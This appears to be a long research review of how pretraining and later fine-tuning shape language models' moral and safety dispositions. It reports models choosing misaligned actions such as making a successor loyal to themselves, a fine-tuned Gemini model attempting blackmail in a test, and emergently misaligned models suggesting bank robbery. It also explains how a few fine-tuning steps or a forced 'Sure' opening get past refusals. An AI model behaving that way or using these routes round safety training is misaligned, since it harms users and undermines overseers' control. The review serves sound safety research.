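The columns may involve different SFT starting points, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, only DPO clearly fits the explanation. PPO and SimPO moved the model no further with a wide gap than with ordinary data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. For SimPO, they point to a training signal that fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a fixed margin.

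DPO also worked less well against the model's existing stance. When the opposing answers were the preferred ones, the model moved towards opposition, but opposition didn't become its main stance. The formula for DPO's ideal model may explain this. It multiplies the probabilities the reference model already gives, so the same preference signal has a smaller effect on a stance that SFT left rare. Suppose a model supports a position in 30% of answers, opposes it in 5% and is neutral in the rest. If training multiplies the weight on support by six, support rises to 72% after the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, whereas the same multiplier on opposition raises it only to 24%.

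### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the opposite design in *Alignment Pretraining*. Pretraining text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and they tested whether training on these makes a model more likely to act that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on web text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

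Each test question offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the "article" questions but not those in the "textbook" questions. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
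|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs choosing well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 preference pairs. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25, so roughly 70% of it remained, although the added instruction may account for part of the change.

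The effect of the bad examples did not persist in the same way, and after post-training the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had a clearer representation of misbehaviour, which post-training could target. Li and colleagues' models pretrained on 4chan posts were easier to steer away from toxicity for a similar reason. But when Tice and colleagues instead added the bad examples late in training, some models remained more misaligned after post-training.

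Two features of the experiment probably made the effects of pretraining look more durable than they usually would be. First, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking, so the models learned little in post-training about the behaviour being tested. Second, the models only had to pick one of two described actions, which is closer to predicting what an AI would do than to doing it.

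OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) supports the second concern. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining that uses specially chosen text. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad examples, then gave it reasoning-focused SFT and reinforcement learning without any safety training. On the original questions, the good examples still led to better results than the bad ones, but by a smaller margin. In realistic conversations, the two versions mostly scored alike, although on one test the bad examples led to better behaviour than the good ones. On agentic tasks, neither version differed significantly on average from a model trained without the examples.

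OpenAI added the documents only after standard pretraining, so earlier exposure could still have a stronger effect. But the result suggests that much of the effect Tice and colleagues measured is specific to situations like those in the documents.

### Teaching safety before the assistant exists

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed how models learn about harm in general. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the context and the risks. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into educational articles about why the request was wrong. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful text.

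The models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Among base models, the attack success rate, or the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful response, was 44% after standard pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining. Safety tuning then brought the rate close to zero for both, so pretraining would no longer have seemed to matter in a test at this point.

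Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. Even harmless training like this can weaken refusals. The attack success rate rose to 38.8% in the standard model but only to 8.4% in the safety-pretrained one, so pretraining had made a difference that was not visible in the models' behaviour right after safety tuning.

They also added the changes one at a time and measured the attack success rate after the mathematics training:

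| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

The remaining fall to about 8% came with the warning tags. It is harder to attribute to the pretraining text alone, because Maini and colleagues also put tagged examples into those models' instruction tuning, and the tags can guide a search that discards risky continuations as the model writes. The drop from 38.8% to 20.0% is therefore a better estimate of the pretraining text's effect. However, part of that drop came from conversations in which an assistant refuses, the kind of example developers normally use in post-training. The study shows that such examples have a lasting effect when included in pretraining, but it does not show that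 ordinary pretraining text gives a model the same disposition.

### Removing knowledge without changing a disposition

In these studies, the most durable effect of pretraining is on what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text after filtering out material related to biological threats. They kept the architecture and the total amount of training the same. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

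On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34 to 37%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored 24 to 27%, where random guessing would score 25%. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

These models never had instruction tuning, so we can't tell from this study how much of the effect survives ordinary post-training. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on papers about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while safeguards added in post-training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, circuit breakers,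 but did nothing to restore the filtered models' knowledge.

Filtering left the models without certain facts, but it did not make them more likely to withhold dangerous information they had. When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it and did well.

Filtering also works differently for dispositions than for facts. Maini and colleagues' model became easier to attack when it was trained on only the safest text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specific scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources, whereas a model can be abusive or compliant without any precise knowledge. But removing text about AI did make Tice and colleagues' base model choose fewer misaligned actions, so filtering can improve some dispositions. That text may have shaped the model's predictions of how an AI would act, which a filter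 can change more easily than a general tendency to comply.

### Does it help to start early?

Tice and colleagues found little advantage in introducing good examples early in pretraining. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the examples ran through all of pretraining and 15.2% when they appeared only in an extra 1% at the end.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage with a different kind of text. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. Each comment responded to the passage before it in line with a written set of values. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end, then gave both the same SFT.

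Among models with 3 billion parameters, the one trained with comments from early on prioritized truthfulness and justice in a set of moral dilemmas, while the one whose comments started late prioritized learning and creativity, as models trained without comments did. The early model also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. The difference was only about 4 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters, but these were also trained on a fifth as much text, so size may not be the reason. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks.

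Post-training still had to connect these values to the assistant. The SFT answers in the main experiment expressed the same values in the same first-person voice. When the researchers used the original answers from public datasets instead, the benefits shrank. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is therefore evidence that early text can make certain values easier to elicit, but it doesn't show that those values appear regardless of later training.

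Work on models' internals suggests the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form very early in pretraining. Directions taken from a base checkpoint still steer the fully post-trained model, even though each stage of post-training changes how strongly the traits show.

Pretraining can also influence the reward models that guide some preference tuning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. Those based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the probabilities of the original pretrained models,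 and it persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. But Llama and Gemma differ in architecture as well as training text, so the comparison doesn't identify what in pretraining caused the difference.

### Where post-training leaves a choice open

Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT quickly sets a model's stances, while Tice and colleagues found that the effects of pretraining survive SFT and DPO. These results are compatible if pretraining matters most on topics that the post-training data barely covers. Bhatia and colleagues' SFT datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, contain many answers on contested topics, so the model had many stances to learn from. Tice and colleagues' post-training data contained little about whether an AI should deceive its developers.

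Google DeepMind found signs that pretraining and fine-tuning both influenced a single model's traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), its researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 fixed prompts, changing only which model had written the answers. Answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fine-tuned model inclined to attempt blackmail in a contrived test and to doubt that the year was 2026, but the original answers, from other companies' models, did not. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended much less on which model had written the answers. It was also stronger in Gemini than in an OLMo model fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that part of it came from pretraining.

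Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied both stages in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a trading world in which a dispatcher assigns crews to voyages. They trained one group of models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Every model then had the same instruction tuning and 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples were consistent with either motive. In new cases where the two conflicted, the models' choices depended on the earlier text. The largest model trained on the charter text followed the charter 90% of the time, and the largest trained on the profit text chose profit 92% of the time.

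The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. A small amount of clear fine-tuning data outweighed a large amount of earlier text.

The earlier text was also a weak substitute for examples. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Earlier training on text about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model.

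This is the most direct test of how the stages interact, and its largest model was far bigger than those in *Value Drifts*, *Alignment Pretraining*, *Safety Pretraining* and *Deep Ignorance*, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. But the charter was fictional, and nothing else in the models' pretraining supported it. Honesty and fairness appear in many ordinary documents, so 164 examples might do much less to displace them. The change would also have been easy to miss in conversation, because after the conflicting examples the model still explained the charter and claimed to prefer following rules over profit about as often as before.

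## How easily does further fine-tuning change a model's conduct, and what does that show?

A small amount of fine-tuning displaced the invented motives in Baines and colleagues' trading world. Refusing harmful requests is a harder test, because developers train it deliberately and check it before release. When fine-tuning on a few examples undoes it, the speed of the change isn't enough to show that safety training only covered up what the model had learned in pretraining, because conduct can be easy to change for other reasons.

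### How quickly refusal gives way

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on about 100 harmful requests with harmful answers could make safety-trained chat models comply with such requests. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened refusal, as *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* recounts. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly compliance rose. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful test requests before fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 22.4% after two training steps, and 87.9% after six.

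In more recent models, whether fine-tuning removes refusals depends on the data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three such models on different datasets. A language model then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions and answers | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
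| Harmless questions the model was inclined to refuse, with ordinary answers | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The second dataset clearly weakened refusal, even though a content classifier found nothing harmful in it. Wang and Hu's group argue that the second and third datasets both train a model to answer instead of declining, but on different inputs. On this view, the danger comes more from the change in behaviour that the examples teach than from their content.

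The study's best test used four datasets with identical answers but differently worded questions, so the answers can't explain differences in the results. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in the four datasets. After fine-tuning, its harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 after training on the original questions. The study ran each version only once, but the harm score rose with the refusal rate across all four datasets.

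However, a high initial refusal rate wasn't enough for training to make the model broadly compliant. The model at first refused 94% of the questions in one dataset and 91% in another. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset and 69% after training on the second. The first dataset contained a superficial cue that the model could learn to disregard, so it could fit the examples without becoming more compliant in general.

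An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal exceeds 1, and a harmful request produces a signal of 2. If a harmless training question produces 1.1, fine-tuning can get it answered by lowering the signal by 0.2 everywhere, and the model still refuses the harmful request, which now produces 1.8. If the training question instead produces 1.9, the signal must fall much further, and a drop of 1.1 would bring the harmful request down to 0.9, so the model would answer that too. But if a cue marks the training questions, fine-tuning can lower the signal only where the cue appears, and the model still refuses the harmful request when the cue is absent.

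This would be reweighting, since the model could go on representing harm exactly as before. The study's evidence about the mechanism is thin, though, because it rests on small differences in 5% of the weights, chosen because training on the refused questions and ordinary training changed them most differently. In those weights, the update from the refused questions had cosine similarities of 0.13 and 0.23 with the updates from two harmful datasets, against 0.04 and 0.20 for the update from ordinary training.

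Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals too, as training on school mathematics did in Maini and colleagues' standard model. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* suggests that how well refusals survive depends partly on how similar the safety data is to the later fine-tuning data. It compares versions of Llama 2 whose safety examples were either similar or dissimilar to that later data. Harmfulness after fine-tuning was up to 10.33 percentage points lower in the versions with dissimilar examples.

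### The first few words of an answer

Qi and colleagues' explanation for the fragility is that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. A language model's probability for a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a product of one probability per token, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Suppose a base model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time, and safety training cuts this to 0.1%. Every answer that begins with "Sure" becomes 900 times less likely, even if no later term in the sum has changed. The model looks safe in testing. But if something else puts "Sure" at the start, the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as it was before safety training.

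Qi and colleagues tested the effect of a refusal opening by writing the first words of base models' answers. The base version of Llama 2 7B normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. With other refusal openings, the rates were 3 to 16%. This is good evidence that base models can already continue a refusal, which is unsurprising because people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to give instructions. The result doesn't show that safety training changed only the opening.

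Researchers compared base and chat models' predictions on the same harmful answers and found that they differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as that beginning got longer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first few tokens most, which helps explain why it needed so few steps.

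Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start by giving half of a harmful answer, so the SFT data contain no examples of stopping midway through one. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so it receives almost no penalty for one.

Some remedies based on this account have worked. Training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made them differ from their base versions deeper into the answer and often made them harder to exploit. Penalizing large changes to the first tokens made refusals more durable under later fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting preference data in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, summed over the response. The suppression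 was still 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually worn off.

A model whose output is only shallowly safe can still detect harm well into its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. Activations at those tokens separated harmful responses from harmless ones, and did so more clearly as the response grew longer. Activations at the model's own last words were much less informative. Partway through a harmful answer, the model had information about the harm but was not using it to stop. Zhao and colleagues' refusal experiments pointed to the same kind of position, so safety training may have taught models to use this information mainly where a turn begins.

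The first tokens of a response can't be the only weak point, however, because *Safety Offset Learning* cites a fine-tuning attack that gets past defences confined to them. Most of Qi and colleagues' measurements also come from Llama 2 and the first Gemma, and developers have since had time to train on examples that extend safe behaviour beyond the first tokens.

### A pull back towards pretraining?

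Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the second account in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They propose that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the distribution of text it learned in pretraining because pretraining used much more data. They call this elasticity, and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to that distribution faster under opposing fine-tuning.

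The argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that gives likely text a high probability can encode it in few bits, so training on several datasets resembles compressing them together with limited capacity. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a small amount of new data harms compression of the smaller dataset much more than that of the larger one. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with

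$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{P}_{p_\theta}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}).$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$, the size of a dataset, acts as the stiffness of its spring. The second factor, the change in the divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's, acts as the stretch. The same force $F$ pulls on every spring, so if the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, a disturbance moves the model 10,000 times further from the alignment data than from the pretraining data.

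Ji and colleagues also tested the idea on real models. Performance on the alignment data fell quickly at first under opposing fine-tuning, then much more slowly once the model neared its pretraining distribution. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Elasticity predicts this pattern, which would be worrying if it held for today's much larger models.

The theorem is weaker support than the experiments because it describes a model that learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. If the datasets were learned together, alignment data one ten-thousandth the size of the pretraining data would carry about 0.01% of the total weight, yet post-training transforms a model's behaviour. Recent examples evidently have an influence far out of proportion to their number. This could explain fragility without any pull towards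 pretraining, since further fine-tuning would override alignment training simply because it came later.

One could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning on data that favours neither refusing nor complying, since harmful examples push a model towards compliance under either explanation. If models had a strong general tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour, almost any further training should trigger it. In *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions left harm scores between 1.00 and 1.13 on the main test, which counts against such a strong tendency in those three models.

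If elasticity is real, a sensible remedy is to change the distribution a model would return to. Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model had longer-lasting refusals, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that elasticity was the reason.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can also change conduct that the new examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were malicious on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a security course, the effect largely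 disappeared. The model therefore seemed to learn from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect after training models on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ideas, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a rank-one change to a single weight matrix.

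The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the usual measure, a single rate of bad conduct, varies with the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can count lost capability as bad conduct. Models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways. For example, OpenAI's models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

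Even the control with educational code doesn't always produce fewer misaligned answers. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen 2.5 14B, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. The first training step favoured misaligned answers slightly more for the insecure version, but this difference did not appear in the trained models' answers.

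### Villains in the pretraining data

To explain why fine-tuning on bad car advice could lead GPT-4o to suggest bank robbery, Wang and colleagues examined features the model had before that training. They trained an SAE on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared feature activations before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation had increased most, then steered the model with each one to see which affected misconduct.

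The most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to predict many kinds of character, and that making a bad character more active is an efficient way to fit thousands of bad answers. On this account, the model also shows that character's other habits.

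OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* finds that the harmful fine-tuning also made some helpful features less active, so emergent misalignment involves more than a single harmful feature growing stronger. Turning some of these helpful features back up could realign the model, but turning down many of the most effective ones in the original model did little to misalign it.

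Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to eight test questions 17 to 35% of the time. Fine-tuning on good advice in the same areas produced almost no misaligned answers. Steering with a single feature raised the rate in Gemma 3 27B to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning, and steering against a feature in misaligned Gemma 2 9B lowered its rate to about 1%. Steering with features chosen at random from those that had changed almost never caused misalignment, so the effect doesn't come simply from disturbing the model.

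To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. But the documents came from a public dataset, used because the models' pretraining data is undisclosed. Also, a document can activate a feature without having taught it to the model.

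Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on the documents themselves. Lightly edited human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material raised the rate to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with incoherence below 10%. Similar questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of only 4.0%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, in which case examples in an assistant's format would make the connection more efficiently than stories about villains. Their experiments can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of machine-written text.

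All four models had already been through post-training, so the experiments show that the features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that they existed in the base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that trait directions, including one for evil, formed in OLMo 3 7B within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These may not be the same features as in the other four models, but they make a pretraining origin much more plausible.

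Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning needs such a structure. He had Qwen 2.5 14B process identical answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of persona directions. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, blocking the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, and that alone may explain why the misconduct did not spread.

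### How general is the bad direction?

If a single persona causes all emergent misalignment, models trained on different bad data should change in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that the difference-in-means directions for misalignment from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, but those datasets had a lot in common. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04).

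Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%. A direction that controls misconduct in one model can therefore have the opposite effect in another, even when both started from the same model. Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average.

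Li and Dai's group propose that misconduct spreads through ordinary generalisation. A fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. This overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any one answer, because the correlation was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest. But in the same models before the harmful training, the correlation was only about −0.07.

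They also argue against the persona explanation by comparing fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed almost no relationship with distance on average (−0.08), but the results ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which fine-tuning switches a model to one evil character everywhere, but fine-tuning could still make a character from pretraining more active on some prompts than on others.

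### Restoring good conduct

Fine-tuning can correct a misaligned model as quickly as it can weaken a model's refusals. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of training steps.

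The recovery was less complete than these scores suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to have suppressed the broad misconduct while leaving more of the original tendency to write insecure code.

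Differences in the length of training answers can make recovery from misalignment look almost instant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that such differences largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers made the answers comparable in length without changing their meaning, they could move models repeatedly between misaligned and aligned conduct. This doesn't show that the OpenAI result had the same cause, but the number of examples needed for recovery is hard to interpret unless the good and bad examples match in length and style.

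### Unusually strong traces

Most of these experiments train a model on thousands of examples of one kind, unlike ordinary post-training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including emergently misaligned ones. They ran unrelated web text through each model before and after its narrow fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens. These differences revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. An AI investigator that could see them identified the general aim of the training for 97% of the models after asking each at most five questions. An investigator without them did so for 12%, even with 50 questions.

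In one model that had learned a false news story, mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training documents removed the signal. This suggests that training on a narrow dataset makes a model carry the topic into unrelated contexts because training doesn't penalise this. The persona features found in emergently misaligned models may be so prominent for the same reason, and a dataset with thousands of different tasks might change those features much less.

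Emergent misalignment can still occur when the bad data is diluted with correct data, though. OpenAI's models became misaligned when only 25% of the health advice in their training data was wrong, or when 75% of the code was wrong. The rest of each dataset was correct material from the same area, so these experiments don't show what would happen if the wrong material were mixed with data from many areas. They are good evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's conduct this way, but weaker evidence about how ordinary post-training shapes it.

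### What a quick reversal can show

The usual argument from reversibility is that six training steps are too few to teach a model how to help with crime, so the ability must have survived safety training. This is probably right about knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data serve as a control, because they never had the relevant knowledge, and they withstood far more training on biological threats than post-training safeguards usually do.

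The result of such a comparison can be expressed as a saving,

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{recover}}}{n_{\text{control}}},$$

where $n_{\text{recover}}$ is the number of steps a model takes to regain the old behaviour and $n_{\text{control}}$ is the number a control takes to learn it for the first time. If both take 120 steps, the saving is zero and the fast recovery says nothing about what survived. In Jain and colleagues' counting task, the saving was about a third for the models with the clearest wrappers.

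Applying this to conduct is harder because compliance is a general habit: a chat model already answers nearly every request, so it may need to learn little to answer harmful ones too, even if it never had a particular tendency to help with crime. The same problem arises with good conduct, since *LIMA*'s base model learned to answer most sensitive prompts safely from very few relevant examples. A model that recovers its good conduct after 120 examples might therefore be relearning it quickly, even if its old disposition did not survive. None of the realignment experiments includes a control that could distinguish these possibilities.

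Both good and bad conduct can return quickly with further fine-tuning. This is a problem for a second form of the argument, in which whatever returns quickly is the model's real character, hidden beneath a layer of safety training. By that rule, six steps of harmful training would show that a model was really bad, and 120 examples of secure code would show that a misaligned model was really good. These conclusions conflict, and models that move back and forth repeatedly don't support either.

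The size of a change in behaviour is also a poor guide to the size of the change inside the model. Suppose, as a simplification, that every harmful request has the same probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer. Then the rise from 1.5% to 87.9% in Llama 2 moves the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, from about −4.2 to 2.0, which could be done by adding 6.2 to a single number. Subtracting 6.2 would restore the refusals, and neither value would be more genuine than the other.

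Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the hidden-character idea more directly, using a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. If safety training were hiding a malicious character, this version should have been broadly malicious from the start. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few specific faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the original discovery, reports that the effect also appears in models not yet trained on human preferences. The bad examples therefore brought out the broad misconduct whether or not there was any safety training to remove.

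A large difference between how quickly a model shifts toward good conduct and toward bad conduct would be more informative than either speed alone. If the good and bad examples matched in number, length and format, and the model consistently changed faster in one direction, its existing dispositions would be a reasonable explanation, but the asymmetry might come from any stage of training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that later training can make good conduct broader and more stable. When they replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement-learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

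They then trained another model, which had learned these traits across many areas through reinforcement learning, to give bad medical advice. Its score on one health test fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 drop in a comparison model. On a test of general misalignment, its score fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. The training made the model's medical advice worse but had mostly limited effects outside medicine. The comparison model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, so the stability may have come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the particular traits it rewarded.

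## Where does a model's moral disposition reside?

A disposition has no location in any obvious sense. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. But the disposition's causal basis, the property that would make the glass break, does have a location. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), this property differs between objects. Some fragile things have an irregular atomic structure, while others have weak bonds between their molecules.

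Models that refuse harmful requests may differ in the same way. In Gemma 2, fine-tuning seems mostly to have strengthened an existing link to refusal, while in OLMo 3 it seems to have built a largely new one. Asking where a moral disposition resides therefore means asking about its causal basis, which may vary from model to model. It could lie in the concepts a model learned from human text, in the links from those concepts to conduct, or in the whole system, including the prompt and the character the model plays. The behaviour may also be too shallow to count as a moral disposition.

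### Concepts learned from human text

The best argument that a model's moral concepts come from pretraining is that later training contains so little of the knowledge those concepts require. Safety examples show an assistant declining certain requests, but they don't explain what cruelty is or what humiliating a colleague has in common with kicking a dog. Yet the trained model handles cases that no example covered. *LIMA*'s training data, for example, included only 13 toxic or malevolent prompts, which can't have contained all that knowledge.

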